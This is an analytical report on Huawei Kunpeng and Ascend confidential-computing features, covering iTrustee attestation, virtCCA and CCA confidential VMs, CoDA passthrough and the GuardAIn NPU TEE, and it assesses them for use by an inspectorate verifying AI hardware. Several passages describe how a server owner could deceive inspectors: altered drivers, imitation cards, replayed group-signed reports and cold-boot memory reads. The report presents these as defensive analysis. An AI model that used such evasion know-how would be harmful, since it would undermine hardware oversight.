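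The checking software is open source too. openEuler, a Linux community that Huawei founded, documents it in *Remote Attestation (Kunpeng Security Library)*. The software has two reference hashes for each TA, one for its program image and one for its memory, and the verifier can compare either or both. An inspector should compare both, because an attack on a running program could change its memory without changing the image.

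A separate attestation service can issue certificates for AKs. In one mode, the AK uses a group signature, which proves that a report came from a genuine server in a group but hides which one. This protects the privacy of cloud customers, but an inspector taking inventory could not tell whether 100 valid reports came from 100 servers or from one server that had replied 100 times. An inspector would therefore want a rule against this mode. By default, the software uses neither the service nor group signatures.

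Anyone relying on the result has to trust Huawei. The sample configuration for the attestation service includes a certificate named "Huawei IT Product CA", which is probably used to verify the processors' own certificates. If Huawei, or someone who had stolen its signing key, certified a key stored outside any Kunpeng processor, the holder of that key could forge reports that passed every check.

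### The versions behind the certificates

According to Huawei's product overview, *Kunpeng BoostKit for Confidential Computing TrustZone Kit*, the operating system as a whole has Common Criteria certification at EAL4+, and its kernel, the small core that controls memory and runs everything else, is certified at EAL6+. Certificates at roughly these levels exist, but it is doubtful that they cover the software on Kunpeng servers.

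France's cybersecurity agency issued the EAL4+ certificate for "iTrustee Version 5.0" after an evaluation by the Thales/CNES laboratory (ANSSI, 2021). Huawei's Kunpeng documentation uses version numbers from 1.1.0 to 1.6.2 for the same operating system. If Huawei numbers its phone and server versions differently, the certificate probably belongs to the phone version, since Huawei displays it on its consumer website beside certificates for phone software. An earlier EAL2+ certificate, recorded in sec-certs' *iTrustee on Kirin 980*, also names a Huawei phone chip.

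sec-certs' *iTrustee Version 5.0*, a record in a public database of security certificates, lists the EAL4+ certificate as active, with validity until 11 November 2026. An inspector relying on it after that date would have to ask ANSSI whether it is still in force.

The evaluation for the certificate considered attackers of "enhanced-basic" ability, the same standard as for iBMC, and assumed secure boot and trustworthy hardware. The security objectives in the record include isolation, trusted storage and the authenticity of TAs. None has remote attestation in its name, so the laboratory may not have tested the function that matters most to an inspector.

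The EAL6+ claim is probably based on a 2023 certificate for the HongMeng Kernel, issued under the Dutch scheme and also recorded by sec-certs. Huawei describes its TEE microkernel as formally verified, meaning that mathematical proofs support its correctness. This is strong evidence about the kernel if Kunpeng servers use the certified version, but the certificate's title does not show whether they do. iTrustee's measuring and signing functions also run as a service on the microkernel, and that service could be faulty even if the kernel is correct.

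### Flaws in the phone version and the time after start-up

Security researchers have found severe flaws in the TEE on earlier Huawei phones. Keys meant to stay in the secure world leaked out, and an error in one trusted application let an attacker run code there with the highest privileges. On a server, an attacker with that much control could probably make iTrustee sign any report.

The researchers told Huawei about the flaws before publishing them, and the French evaluation came later. The server version has also changed a good deal, so a flaw from an old phone may not exist on a Kunpeng server. But Huawei cites the operating system's long use on phones as evidence of its reliability. If that history is relevant to servers, the flaws found on phones are partly relevant too. Even if those flaws are gone, they showed that a mistake in a single TA can endanger the whole secure world. That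 is a good argument for Huawei's technical review of new TAs, and an inspectorate's own program would deserve the same scrutiny.

Mao and Chang argue more generally that secure boot checks a TrustZone system when it starts, but hardly anything checks the secure world afterwards, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in a running TEE can stay there undetected. The only deployed tool they name for measuring applications inside a TrustZone TEE is for the open-source system OP-TEE, and they consider its coverage too narrow.

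This criticism overlooks iTrustee, which also measures TAs on request while they run. Huawei added remote attestation to its white paper in July 2022. But much of the criticism still applies to iTrustee. Huawei describes measuring TAs but does not describe measuring iTrustee itself after start-up, although iTrustee takes the measurements and can use the keys. Measurements on request can also miss changes made between checks. If an attacker alters a TA at 10:05 and restores it at 10:55, a check at 11:00 will not detect the change.

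Mao and Chang's proposed remedy, also called PDRIMA, measures the TEE's kernel and applications, repeats the measurements at set intervals and logs sensitive events such as calls to a TA. Hashes link the log's entries, much as in a TPM's registers, so nobody can delete an entry unnoticed. A verifier receives the log with a signature. In the example, the log might show the suspicious call at 10:05 even though the TA looked normal by 11:00.

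They built a prototype on OP-TEE and a Raspberry Pi 3B+, a cheap single-board computer. Starting the TEE took 376 milliseconds instead of 285. Loading a small TA took 63 milliseconds without measurement, 80 with it, and 88 when the measurement was also compared against reference values. These delays would hardly matter on a server that runs for months.

PDRIMA would not fully solve the problem, because it runs inside the TEE's kernel and keeps its log and registers in memory that the kernel controls. An attacker who took over the kernel could switch off the measurements or falsify the log. Mao and Chang also exclude physical attacks from their threat model, and an inspector would have to worry about such attacks by an owner. For iTrustee, a similar log would be a clear improvement against attackers who control only a TA, but Huawei would have to add it, because only Huawei can change iTrustee.

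### A true signature on a false count

Suppose a server has eight Ascend NPUs, iTrustee has no flaws, and Huawei has approved an inspectorate's TA that counts the NPUs and signs the result. Normally, the NPU driver runs under Linux, and the TA gets the count from a client application that queries the driver.

The owner installs an altered driver that lists only four NPUs. Secure boot does not prevent this, because by default a Kunpeng server does not check the operating system's signature. The TA receives the number four and signs it. The inspector finds that the processor is genuine, the TA is unaltered and the signature is fresh. The count is still wrong, because attestation proves which program signed it but can't prove that the program received correct data.

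If each NPU had its own signing key, the TA could send each one a random number and check the signed replies, which the host could not forge. The host could still withhold the random number from four of the NPUs. Four valid replies would prove that the owner has at least four NPUs, but an inspector enforcing a limit of four needs to know that there are no more than four.

Evidence about an NPU has to be signed by the NPU itself, and an inspector could also check that signature directly, without iTrustee. The TA would then be useful mainly between inspections, for example to query the NPUs every hour and keep a record that the owner cannot edit.

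## Confidential virtual machines on Kunpeng with virtCCA and Arm CCA

An inspectorate that wanted to run a reporting program on the host could avoid Huawei's approval process for trusted applications by putting the program in a confidential virtual machine (cVM). A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Software called a hypervisor runs several of them on one server and divides the hardware among them. The hypervisor and the server's administrator can normally read a virtual machine's memory, but they can't read a cVM's.

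Unlike a trusted application, a cVM contains a whole Linux system and any ordinary programs its user installs. Huawei presents this as the main advantage of cVMs over traditional TrustZone applications. An inspectorate could update its program whenever it liked. Huawei still has some control, because each server needs a TEE licence. Without one, the administrator can't turn on cVMs in the BIOS, according to Huawei's *Availability*.

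Huawei provides confidential virtual machines (cVMs) in two ways. On Kunpeng chips without dedicated cVM hardware, virtCCA builds them using TrustZone. The Kunpeng 950 has dedicated hardware that follows Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA).

### How virtCCA keeps the hypervisor out

Arm processors have four levels of privilege. Applications run at EL0, the operating system at EL1, the hypervisor at EL2 and the most privileged firmware at EL3. TrustZone gives the secure world its own versions of the lower three levels (*CCX*, 2026). Arm added the secure version of EL2, called S-EL2, only in version 8.4 of its architecture. Software at S-EL2 can isolate several operating systems from one another inside the secure world, which cVMs require.

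*virtCCA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) puts the cVMs in the secure world but leaves the hypervisor, Linux's KVM, in the normal world. A small program at S-EL2, the TrustZone Management Monitor (TMM), mediates between them. KVM still schedules the cVMs and decides how much memory each one gets, but only the TMM can access their memory and registers. *TwinVisor* (2021), an earlier design for Arm servers, gives the reason for this split: commercial hypervisors have grown large and full of vulnerabilities, so moving one into the secure world would bring those vulnerabilities into it. The TMM has only about 4,000 lines of code, which Xu and colleagues consider short enough for formal verification, though they do not report a proof.

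A cVM goes through these steps:

1. When the server starts, its firmware reserves a block of memory and sets a hardware filter so that only the secure world can reach it. The administrator chooses between 4 GB and 512 GB in the BIOS, or lets the BIOS reserve as much as it can, according to Huawei.
2. A user sends the host an operating system kernel, a temporary file system and the settings for a new cVM. KVM asks the TMM to create it.
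3. The TMM allocates memory from the reserved block, copies the initial code and data into it, and hashes them.
4. KVM activates the cVM. The TMM keeps the initial hash unchanged from then on.
5. The cVM runs until something interrupts it. The processor then enters the TMM, which saves the cVM's registers and clears sensitive values before it returns control to KVM.
6. When KVM destroys the cVM, the TMM erases the memory.

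The TMM also controls how a cVM's addresses translate into real memory addresses. Two cVMs may both use address 1,000, which the processor translates to 81,000 in real memory for one and 95,000 for the other. In an ordinary virtual machine, the hypervisor writes the translation table and could point any entry at any memory in order to read it. In virtCCA, only the TMM can write the table. TrustZone also stops plug-in devices in the normal world from reading secure memory directly.

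The host can read everything a cVM sends or receives, because network and disk traffic passes through a shared buffer (64 MB by default, according to Huawei's *Constraints*). The cVM has to encrypt any data that must stay secret. The host can also send the cVM false interrupts, or not run it at all. An owner could switch off an inspectorate's cVM at any time, and the inspectorate would know only that the reports had stopped.

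Huawei's *Security Features of the Kunpeng BoostKit for Confidential Computing TEE Kit* states that even attackers with the highest system privilege cannot access code and data in a cVM. Xu and colleagues make a narrower claim, which excludes side-channel attacks, flaws in the cVM's own software and anyone with physical access to the server. Huawei itself recommends turning off simultaneous multithreading because running two threads on one core may open side channels.

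### A version for older chips

Many servers have no S-EL2, so Xu and colleagues built a second version of virtCCA that puts the TMM at EL3, inside the processor's most privileged firmware. The secure world on these chips has no second address translation to keep the cVMs apart, so the TMM makes each cVM's own page tables read-only. When the cVM's operating system tries to change a table, the processor enters the TMM, which checks that the new entry points to memory belonging to that cVM.

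This version needs more changes to the cVM's Linux kernel, about 2,100 lines compared with 1,300. It is probably also riskier, because a flaw in a program at EL3 could expose the whole machine, including iTrustee.

The researchers ran the EL3 version on a Kunpeng 920, but Huawei's product uses S-EL2, according to Huawei's *Kunpeng BoostKit for Confidential Computing TEE Kit*. The prototype shows that cVMs are feasible on older Kunpeng servers. Owners of those servers would still need Huawei to release suitable firmware, since secure boot rejects any other firmware.

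### What the tests measured

Xu and colleagues tested the S-EL2 version on an early Armv8.4 server with 64 cores and 64 GB of memory, and the EL3 version on a Kunpeng 920 server with 256 GB. Each cVM had two virtual processors and 512 MB of memory, which is very small for a data centre. They compared each cVM with an ordinary virtual machine on the same server.

Pure calculation was hardly slower, by 1.8% on the S-EL2 server and 0.8% on the other. Switching between worlds took more time. A signal from one virtual processor to another took 3.42 microseconds instead of 1.93 with S-EL2, and 7.26 instead of 2.65 without it. How much this matters depends on how often a program communicates with the outside. The changes below follow from the raw results in the paper:

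| Workload | S-EL2 version | EL3 version |
|---|---|---|
| Apache, a web server | 15% slower | 26% faster |
| Memcached, an in-memory cache | 14% slower | 68% faster |
| Redis, an in-memory database | 1% slower | 15% faster |
| MongoDB, a document database | 17% faster | 24% slower |
| Hackbench, a stress test of Linux scheduling | 4% slower | 17% slower |

The EL3 version can be faster than an ordinary virtual machine because it skips one of the two address translations. But the performance figures in the paper's text conflict with its raw results, so at least one set must be wrong. The text gives a 29.7% slowdown for Apache with S-EL2, about twice the slowdown in the raw results. For the EL3 version, the text gives a 33.8% loss for Memcached and a 64.3% gain for Hackbench, while the raw results show a gain for Memcached and a loss for Hackbench. With either set of figures, the slowdown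 would be acceptable for many cloud services and would not matter for a program that runs once an hour to sign a report.

Five of the paper's ten authors work at Huawei, and a Huawei research grant supported some of the others, so the paper is largely the manufacturer's own evaluation. The team also ran 18 test cases to check that the TMM's functions follow the specification, including how they handle bad inputs and isolation between cVMs. The paper's argument that the TMM would withstand a skilled attacker is based on an analysis of the design.

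### What virtCCA lacks beside full CCA

Arm introduced CCA with version 9 of its architecture in 2021. openEuler's *Introduction to Arm CCA* describes two worlds that CCA adds to the normal and secure ones. The Realm world holds the cVMs, and the Root world holds the firmware at EL3. A Realm Management Monitor (RMM) does the job that the TMM does in virtCCA.

CCA hardware records which world each page of memory belongs to and checks every access, so KVM can give memory to a cVM and take it back while the server is running. virtCCA relies on TrustZone's filter, which can divide memory into only eight regions, so it has to reserve one fixed block at start-up. If an administrator reserves 200 GB and the cVMs use 50 GB, the other 150 GB goes unused. CCA also separates cVMs from trusted applications in hardware. In virtCCA they share the secure world, and the TMM presumably has to keep them apart.

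Memory encryption is the difference that matters most to an inspector. Huawei's white paper describes the Realm world as having encrypted memory, whereas TrustZone does not by itself encrypt the contents of the memory modules. Without encryption, someone standing at the server could chill the modules so that they keep their data for a while without power, then read them in another machine (a cold-boot attack). They could also probe the wires between processor and memory. Xu and colleagues leave both attacks out of their threat model.

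Huawei's product goes further than the paper by offering memory encryption. *Enabling Secure Memory Encryption* describes hardware that encrypts all data written to secure memory and decrypts it when it is read. The encryption helps against "certain cold boot and physical attacks", but it is off by default, even when the TEE is on. The administrator has to enable it in the BIOS and restart the server.

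Leaving this setting off adds a modest risk for a cloud customer and a larger one for an inspector, because the owner being inspected has unlimited access to the server and controls its BIOS. An owner who read an inspectorate's keys out of unencrypted memory could use them to forge the program's reports. The inspector would need evidence that encryption was on when the server started. The attestation token has a field for the platform's configuration that could include this setting, but Huawei's attestation guide does not specify whether it does.

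It is also unclear whether the newest hardware, the Kunpeng 950, encrypts memory. Huawei's feature list for virtCCA includes memory encryption, but its list for the Kunpeng 950 does not. Huawei may have omitted it because it considers memory encryption a built-in part of CCA.

### The attestation token

A program inside a cVM can request signed evidence from the TMM at any time. A change by the developer chenzheng adds a call for this to the code for Linux kernels in cVMs. The program passes in the verifier's random number and gets back a token. A separate call fetches the certificate for the processor's key.

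The token has two parts with different keys. The processor holds the Initial Attestation Key (IAK), which the manufacturer installs during production together with its certificate. At each start, the firmware generates a second key, the cVM attestation key (CAK), and hands it to the TMM. If *K* is the public half of the CAK, *f* the platform's identity and firmware hashes, *n* the verifier's random number, *r* the initial hash of the cVM and *e* any hashes added later, the two signatures are in essence

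*p* = Sign(IAK, *H*(*K*) ‖ *f*)

*t* = Sign(CAK, *n* ‖ *r* ‖ *e*)

The first signature covers the platform token, and the second covers the cVM token. The hash of *K* links the two tokens, so nobody can combine a platform token from one server with a cVM token from another. Only the cVM token contains the random number. The platform token describes the firmware as it was when the server started.

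The format follows Arm's. IETF's *CCA Reference Attestation Token* (2026), a draft from the body that publishes internet standards, defines it, and Arm's *Download and inspect the attestation token* shows an example. The main fields are:

| Field | Part | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation ID | Platform | The design of the platform |
| Instance ID | Platform | The individual processor |
| Configuration | Platform | Hardware options |
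| Life cycle | Platform | Whether the chip is in normal use or, for example, open for debugging |
| Firmware measurements | Platform | A hash for each piece of firmware |
| Challenge | cVM | The verifier's random number |
| Initial measurement | cVM | A hash of the cVM as the TMM created it |
| Extensible measurements | cVM | Hashes added while the cVM starts and runs |

An inspector taking inventory can use the instance ID to tell one Kunpeng processor from another, but the ID does not identify the Ascend cards plugged into the host.

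Xu and colleagues write that an attacker who compromised the TMM still could not forge a report that passes verification, because the TMM has no access to the IAK. This holds if the attacker replaces the TMM before the server starts, since the platform token would then contain the wrong hash. But an attacker who exploits a flaw in the running TMM seems able to forge such a report, because the platform token would still contain the genuine TMM's hash and the attacker could use the CAK to sign a cVM token with any measurement.

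### How a verifier checks it

Huawei's *Remote Attestation* gives an overview of the procedure. The verifier sends a hash of the IAK's public key to an attestation server, which returns the key's certificate chain and the expected hashes of the platform's firmware. The verifier checks the certificates and both parts of the token, then compares the measurements with the expected values. If everything matches, it can open an encrypted connection and send the key that unlocks the cVM's disk. An inspectorate could use this last step to keep its program's data secret until it had verified the cVM.

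In the sample code that comes with the development kit, the cVM supplies the certificate. This is just as safe, as long as the verifier already has a trusted copy of the root certificate. openEuler's *Attestation Samples* lists the checks in order: the certificate chain, the token's signature, the random number and the initial measurement. If the cVM started through a boot loader, the client also recomputes the extensible measurements from a log of the start-up, as a verifier does with a TPM's registers, and compares them with those in the token.

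The list does not include comparing the platform's firmware hashes with expected values, so a verifier following it would accept a genuine Kunpeng server with an outdated and vulnerable TMM. Huawei's setup guide, titled *Remote Attestation* like the overview, adds this comparison, which the client makes using a file of expected hashes. Huawei says the client's code is only a reference, so an inspectorate would have to write and test its own verifier.

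The inspectorate can use an open-source tool to calculate the cVM's expected hash without the owner's help. The tool takes the cVM's firmware, its number of virtual processors and its device tree, a file that describes the cVM's virtual hardware, so changing from four virtual processors to eight changes the expected hash. Huawei's guide describes obtaining the device tree by starting the cVM once on the host and saving the file. If the owner produces the file this way, the inspectorate should read it before accepting it.

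The platform's expected hashes have to come from Huawei, which ships them with the BIOS. Huawei's example has separate hashes for six pieces of firmware. Huawei says it supplies the TMM as an encrypted file that the BIOS decrypts, so an inspector cannot reproduce the hashes from source code. The inspector can confirm that a server started the TMM Huawei released, but has to trust Huawei about what that TMM does.

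Evidence can also cover individual programs inside the cVM. According to Huawei's *Change Description* for version 1.0.0, the first release of virtCCA included results from Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture, which hashes files as the system loads them. The cVM's own kernel computes these hashes, so they are only as trustworthy as that kernel. An inspectorate could rely on them if it chose the kernel, but would have less reason to trust them if the owner set up the cVM, unless it reviewed the owner's kernel first.

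### Confidential containers

Cloud companies often package a program and the files it needs as a container. Containers on one server normally share its Linux kernel, so the administrator can look inside them. Kata, an open-source project, runs containers in small virtual machines, and Huawei uses cVMs as those machines. The customer gets encrypted container images, signature checks and remote attestation. According to Huawei's *Change Description* for each release, version 1.3.0 made containers start faster, and version 1.5.0 extended the tool for calculating expected hashes to containers. Huawei's *Feature Updates* reports that since version 1.7.0 a confidential container can also run an AI model on a single Ascend card. A verifier could then check the software that sends work to that card.

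### Which Kunpeng servers have it

The name "Kunpeng 920" covers chips with different capabilities. Huawei's TEE Kit, the product that contains virtCCA, supports only the 7270Z, 7280Z, 7250Y and 7260Y versions of a newer model. An inspector would need the host processor's exact model number to know whether it can run a cVM.

| Processor | Technology | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Older Kunpeng 920, without S-EL2 | virtCCA with the TMM at EL3 | Research prototype |
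| Newer Kunpeng 920 | virtCCA with the TMM at S-EL2, in the TEE Kit | Documented product; needs a licence |
| Kunpeng 950 | Arm CCA with the RMM, in the CCA Kit | Documented product with fewer listed features |

Huawei is still developing the TEE Kit. According to its *Change Description* for each release, version 1.4.0 let cloud operators manage cVMs through OpenStack, a common open-source platform, and version 1.6.0 added live migration, which moves a running cVM to another server. Live migration helps an operator who needs to repair a machine, but an inspectorate whose program should stay on one server would have to check the instance ID in every token. A cVM with a directly attached device, such as an NPU, cannot migrate this way.

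Native CCA was still a plan when Huawei published its white paper in September 2025. Huawei now documents a CCA Kit for the Kunpeng 950, whose listed features include attestation, directly attached devices, confidential containers and faster Chinese encryption algorithms. Live migration and keys bound to one cVM appear only in the TEE Kit's feature list. Huawei says it installs the RMM at the factory and supplies updates. The BIOS decrypts the RMM at start-up, as it does the TMM.

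The rest of the software is more open. openEuler publishes the kernels for the host and the cVM, and Huawei's *Obtaining the cVM Reference Measurements* uses a tool from openEuler's CCA code to calculate the expected hashes. openEuler's introduction to CCA describes only basic support for creating and destroying cVMs and obtaining their attestation reports, which would be enough for a small reporting program.

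Moving such a program from a newer Kunpeng 920 to a 950 should be fairly easy, because virtCCA copies most of CCA's interfaces. Xu and colleagues count 37 compatible functions and four new ones, all for managing memory. The inspectorate would mainly need new expected hashes and a verifier that accepts both kinds of platform.

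## Protecting workloads on the Ascend processor itself

A confidential virtual machine (cVM) keeps a server's administrator out of the Kunpeng processor's memory, but most of an AI model's computation runs on the NPU card. The model's weights, the user's prompt and the intermediate results sit in the card's memory, where the host's driver can normally read and change them.

Huawei has two approaches to protecting workloads on the card. CoDA (Confidential Device Assignment) uses the Kunpeng processor to cut the rest of the host off from the card. The card needs no security features of its own, but because it plays no part in its own protection, it can't prove anything about itself to an inspector. In the other approach, the NPU itself shuts the host out. Researchers at Huawei and ETH Zurich built a prototype of this on an Ascend 910A, and Huawei's white paper describes a similar system, the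 NPU TEE.

### How CoDA cuts the host off

An accelerator card exchanges data with the server over PCIe, the standard connection for plug-in devices. The server's processor sends commands to the card, and the card reads and writes the server's memory by itself (direct memory access, or DMA). CoDA has to control traffic in both directions. Otherwise the host could read a model out of the card's memory, or direct the card to copy a cVM's memory to a place the host can read.

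Two components of the Kunpeng processor do this together. The PCI protection controller (PCIPC) sits in the root complex, the part of the processor where the PCIe connections begin. Huawei's *Device Passthrough (Physical Functions)* describes it as a selector on the bus. Once a card belongs to a cVM, only the TEE can reach it, not host software.

The system memory management unit (SMMU) translates the addresses that the card uses for DMA. According to Huawei, CoDA keeps a separate translation table for the card in the secure world, where the host can't edit it. For example, if a cVM occupies real addresses 600,000 to 699,999, the table might map the card's address 5,000 to 605,000. If every entry points into the cVM's own range, the card can't reach another cVM's memory, whatever commands the host sends it.

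The cVM and the card can then exchange data directly, instead of passing it through a buffer shared with the host. In Huawei's tests with a solid-state drive, a cVM read and wrote as fast as an ordinary virtual machine, and about twice as fast as with VirtIO, a common software substitute for direct access. Huawei does not give a figure for NPUs.

CoDA works with cards from different manufacturers. Huawei's *Enabling Confidential Device Passthrough* lists NVIDIA's A100 and L20 among the verified devices, and Huawei also has a guide for another accelerator, the MX C500. Huawei developed CoDA to work with the chips it already had, whereas TDISP, the industry's standard alternative, builds the protection into PCIe and generally requires new chips or protocols.

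Li's public patch, *kvm : add coda feature*, adds CoDA to openEuler's Linux kernel. It changes 19 files, including parts of the KVM hypervisor and the PCI code. Outsiders can read this code to check how the host requests protection, but they cannot check how the TMM enforces isolation against the host, because customers receive the TMM as an encrypted file.

### Isolation by root port

Each PCIe connection leaves the processor through a root port. PCIPC's early design isolated traffic by root port, so everything behind one port had to move into the secure world together.

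This was a problem for shared cards. The SR-IOV standard lets one network card appear as several virtual cards, each serving a different virtual machine. If eight virtual machines shared a card, an operator could not give one virtual card to a cVM and leave the other seven outside the secure world.

Huawei's updated design lets the host's driver keep control of the physical card and set up the virtual ones. The SMMU then uses a normal table for the physical card's DMA and a secure table for the virtual cards'. Huawei's *SR-IOV Passthrough* describes the same method for the CCA version.

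Huawei added SR-IOV support in version 1.4.0 of virtCCA for one model of solid-state drive and two kinds of network card. The list does not include NPUs, so a cVM probably has to take a whole NPU. If two NPUs shared a root port through a switch, isolating devices by port would presumably put both in the secure world, even if the customer needed only one.

### A card that nobody has identified

With ordinary software, an owner could alter the NPU driver on the host so that it reported false information to an inspector. CoDA solves this problem by running the driver inside the cVM, since an inspectorate that had built the cVM would have chosen the driver itself.

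The cVM still can't verify what device it is connected to. Huawei's *Enabling Device Passthrough* states that virtCCA's version of passthrough does not support device authentication, and a separate page with the same title for the Kunpeng 950 states the same about the CCA version. An owner could install a device that imitates an Ascend 910C, and the driver would accept it if the imitation were good enough. The cVM's attestation token would look the same as with a genuine card, because the token describes only the Kunpeng processor's firmware and the cVM.

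A malicious card could also read the inspectorate's program. An SMMU can translate addresses in two stages. Stage 2 confines a card to one virtual machine's memory, and stage 1 lets that machine's operating system restrict the card further, for example to a few buffers. Huawei's passthrough does not support stage 1, so on the Kunpeng 950, as Huawei acknowledges, it can't stop a malicious device from reaching unauthorised memory within the virtual machine. If the program kept a signing key in that memory, a card built by the owner could copy the key.

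The connection between the server and the card is another weak point. Huawei writes that CoDA aims to "encrypt and isolate" the path to the device, but also that the device does not need to support encryption. A card that can't decrypt has to receive its data unencrypted, unless software on both sides adds encryption. Someone with physical access to the server could put a probe between the card and its slot and record the traffic.

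These gaps are tolerable for a customer who trusts the cloud company to install genuine cards and mainly worries about a dishonest administrator or a hacked host. But an inspector would need the NPU to report its own identity, which CoDA cannot make it do.

### The NPU as its own boundary

*GUARDAIN* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that trusts only the NPU and treats the whole host as hostile, including its operating system, driver and AI software. GuardAIn succeeds Ascend-CC, the group's 2024 design. Both run on a 910A with modified firmware and need no TEE on the host, whereas Nvidia's confidential computing for the H100 requires a cVM there.

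The design involves three parties who don't trust one another. For example, a hospital might send patient records to a software company's model running on a cloud provider's NPU. The hospital wants to hide the records from both companies, and the software company wants to hide its model from the hospital and the cloud provider.

Four parts of the 910A share the work. Its 32 AI cores do the matrix calculations, and four general-purpose cores called AI CPUs do the encryption. The control CPU runs the firmware and decides which parts of the NPU's memory the host can reach. The task scheduler hands out the work. One calculation goes through these steps:

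1. The software company and the hospital each agree on a secret key with the NPU. They use Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two parties derive a shared secret over a connection that others can read. The NPU also sends its signed firmware version.
2. The two parties encrypt the model and the records. The host copies both into the NPU's memory and sends the command to run the model.
3. The task scheduler tells the control CPU to remove the host's access to that memory. The control CPU does this by deleting the relevant entries from the NPU's own SMMU. If this fails, the NPU stops.
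4. The NPU checks the list of tasks that the host has prepared.
5. The AI CPUs decrypt the model and the records in place.
6. The NPU runs the model, and the AI CPUs encrypt the result with the hospital's key.
7. The NPU overwrites the records with zeros and gives the host access to the encrypted result.

Step 3 must come before step 5, because the host could read the model if the NPU decrypted it before the memory was locked. The host can interrupt the NPU between the two steps, but the task scheduler does not start decryption until it receives confirmation that the memory is locked. The model stays decrypted in locked memory for the next request, so the NPU has to process only the new records.

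GuardAIn tightens the rules for returning memory to the host. A hostile host could give the model's address as the output address, then wait for the NPU to unlock it. To prevent this, the control CPU keeps a list of all allocated memory and rejects any output that would overlap with that memory. Only the task scheduler can request changes to the host's access.

The key exchange also provides some of the evidence that CoDA lacks. Because the session keys depend on the chip's own root key, an emulated NPU can't take part. If the cloud provider installs an old firmware version, the two customers can see this and withhold their data. An imitation card could forward the messages to a genuine NPU elsewhere, but only that NPU would have the keys, so the calculation would have to run on it.

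Dhar and colleagues assume that the cloud provider runs the certificate system that customers use to recognise a genuine NPU. An inspector checking that provider would want the certificates to come from Huawei instead.

### Task attestation with three operators

The host divides a model's calculation into tasks. Each task points to an operator, a small program in the NPU's memory. The host writes the list of tasks before the NPU's memory is locked, so it could still add one that copies the model's weights into the result. Task attestation checks that the NPU will run only the operators the model's provider chose, in the right order.

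Dhar and colleagues illustrate this with three operators. *B*₁ copies two matrices from the host to the NPU, *B*₂ multiplies them, and *B*₃ copies the product back. The check uses message authentication codes (MACs), short tags that only someone with the secret key can compute. If *k* is the key that the model provider shares with the NPU, the model provider computes a tag for each operator and then one for the whole sequence:

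*b*₁ = MAC(*k*, *B*₁), and likewise *b*₂ and *b*₃

*q* = MAC(*k*, *b*₁ ‖ *b*₂ ‖ *b*₃)

It sends *q* to the data provider. The host loads the operators into the NPU's memory, say at addresses 10, 20 and 30, and tells the data provider this list of addresses, *a*. If *d* is the key that the data provider shares with the NPU, the data provider computes two more tags and sends them to the NPU through the host:

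*p*₁ = MAC(*d*, *a*)

*p*₂ = MAC(*d*, *q*)

After the NPU has locked the host out, the task scheduler reads the addresses in the actual task list, *a*′, and stops unless

MAC(*d*, *a*′) = *p*₁

The AI CPUs then decrypt the operators at those addresses, check each one's tag and compute the sequence tag again. If *q*′ is the new sequence tag, they continue only if

MAC(*d*, *q*′) = *p*₂

Only then do they decrypt the model's weights.

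Each check catches tampering that the other can miss. Suppose the host adds a fourth task, at address 40, that leaks the weights. If the host told the data provider about only three addresses, the first check fails. If the host reported all four, the first check succeeds, because the data provider computed a tag for whatever list it received. But the second check fails, because the model provider's tag covers three operators and the NPU now finds four.

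The tags seem to leave a gap, because a task also contains the address of the data that its operator should process, and the published protocol puts only the operators' addresses into *a*. The paper does not explain what stops the host from giving a genuine multiplication operator the address of the wrong matrix. That wouldn't let the host read the result, but it could make the result wrong.

The NPU does not run the model if a check fails, and it does not issue a statement about the tasks to anyone else. An inspector who is neither the model provider nor the data provider would therefore learn nothing, although the same tags could become part of a signed report on what a chip computes.

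### What the protection costs

The prototype's overhead is small except with short inputs to small models. Dhar and colleagues compared GuardAIn with the same software running unprotected on the same chip:

| Workload | Added time |
|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-125M answering a 50-token input | 16.03% |
| GPT-Neo-125M answering a 500-token input | 5.34% |
| GPT-Neo-125M answering a 2,000-token input | 0.91% |
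| Llama3-ChatQA-1.5-8B answering an input of about 2,000 tokens | 0.028% |
| Training NanoGPT-162M, four examples at a time | 0.16% |
| Training ResNet-152, 256 images at a time | 0.00034% |

The relative overhead shrinks as the input grows, because encryption time rises in proportion to the number of tokens (word fragments) in the input, while the model's calculation time rises roughly with the square of that number. Larger models also spend more time calculating, so encryption adds a smaller share. The overhead stayed below 0.1% for every Llama model tested with one request at a time. The protection did not change the models' answers.

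Loading a model takes longer, but this happens only once. GPT-Neo took about 0.17 seconds more to load, an increase of 50% to 71%. For Llama-2-7B, just changing the host's access to the memory takes about 7 seconds if the NPU handles it in 4-kilobyte pages. With 1-gigabyte pages, each change takes about 15 microseconds and the model fills about 14 pages, so the total would be around 0.2 milliseconds.

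GuardAIn's main addition to the 2024 design is support for training. In a training step, the model makes a prediction, the software works out how each weight contributed to the error, and the software then adjusts the weights. The model provider combines the operators for all three parts into one sequence ahead of time, so task attestation can cover the whole step.

The training results are encouraging, but the models are tiny by current standards. The researchers say that training even Llama-2-7B would have been too expensive, since it takes 184,000 GPU hours. Their results don't suggest that a larger model would have more overhead on a single chip, but large models don't fit on one.

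### One chip, one customer

GuardAIn can protect a model running on one NPU, or independent copies of a model on several, but not a model split across NPUs. Training a large model requires splitting it across many NPUs that constantly exchange intermediate results, and GuardAIn would have to encrypt all this traffic. The 910A's AI CPUs encrypt at most 6.1 gigabytes per second, while the link between 910A chips carries 480 gigabits, or 60 gigabytes, per second, so encryption would be about ten times too slow. Dhar and colleagues say that solving this would take dedicated encryption hardware, which a firmware update can't provide.

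Under GuardAIn, the NPU also can't serve several customers at once. The host sets up the NPU's address translation tables, so GuardAIn can't keep two customers' data apart if the host is hostile. The researchers defend this limit by arguing that a large language model fills most of a chip's memory anyway.

The threat model excludes denial of service, side-channel attacks, flaws in a model's own operators, and attempts to reconstruct a model by querying it many times. The host can still see the model's structure, because the AI software needs it to prepare tasks, though the model provider can disguise the layer names.

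The paper argues that a cloud provider with physical access to the NPU could not break the protection, because all data entering and leaving the NPU is encrypted. But the decrypted model stays in the card's memory for as long as it is loaded. This high-bandwidth memory sits in the same package as the processor, so reading it would probably take specialised equipment. An inspector would have to consider that the owner might have such equipment, and the paper reports no tests of the protection against it.

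The NPU also blocks debugging and profiling commands while it is protected, because an attacker could use them to extract data. This is sensible for a cloud customer, but it would also block tools an inspector might want for measuring how busy a chip is.

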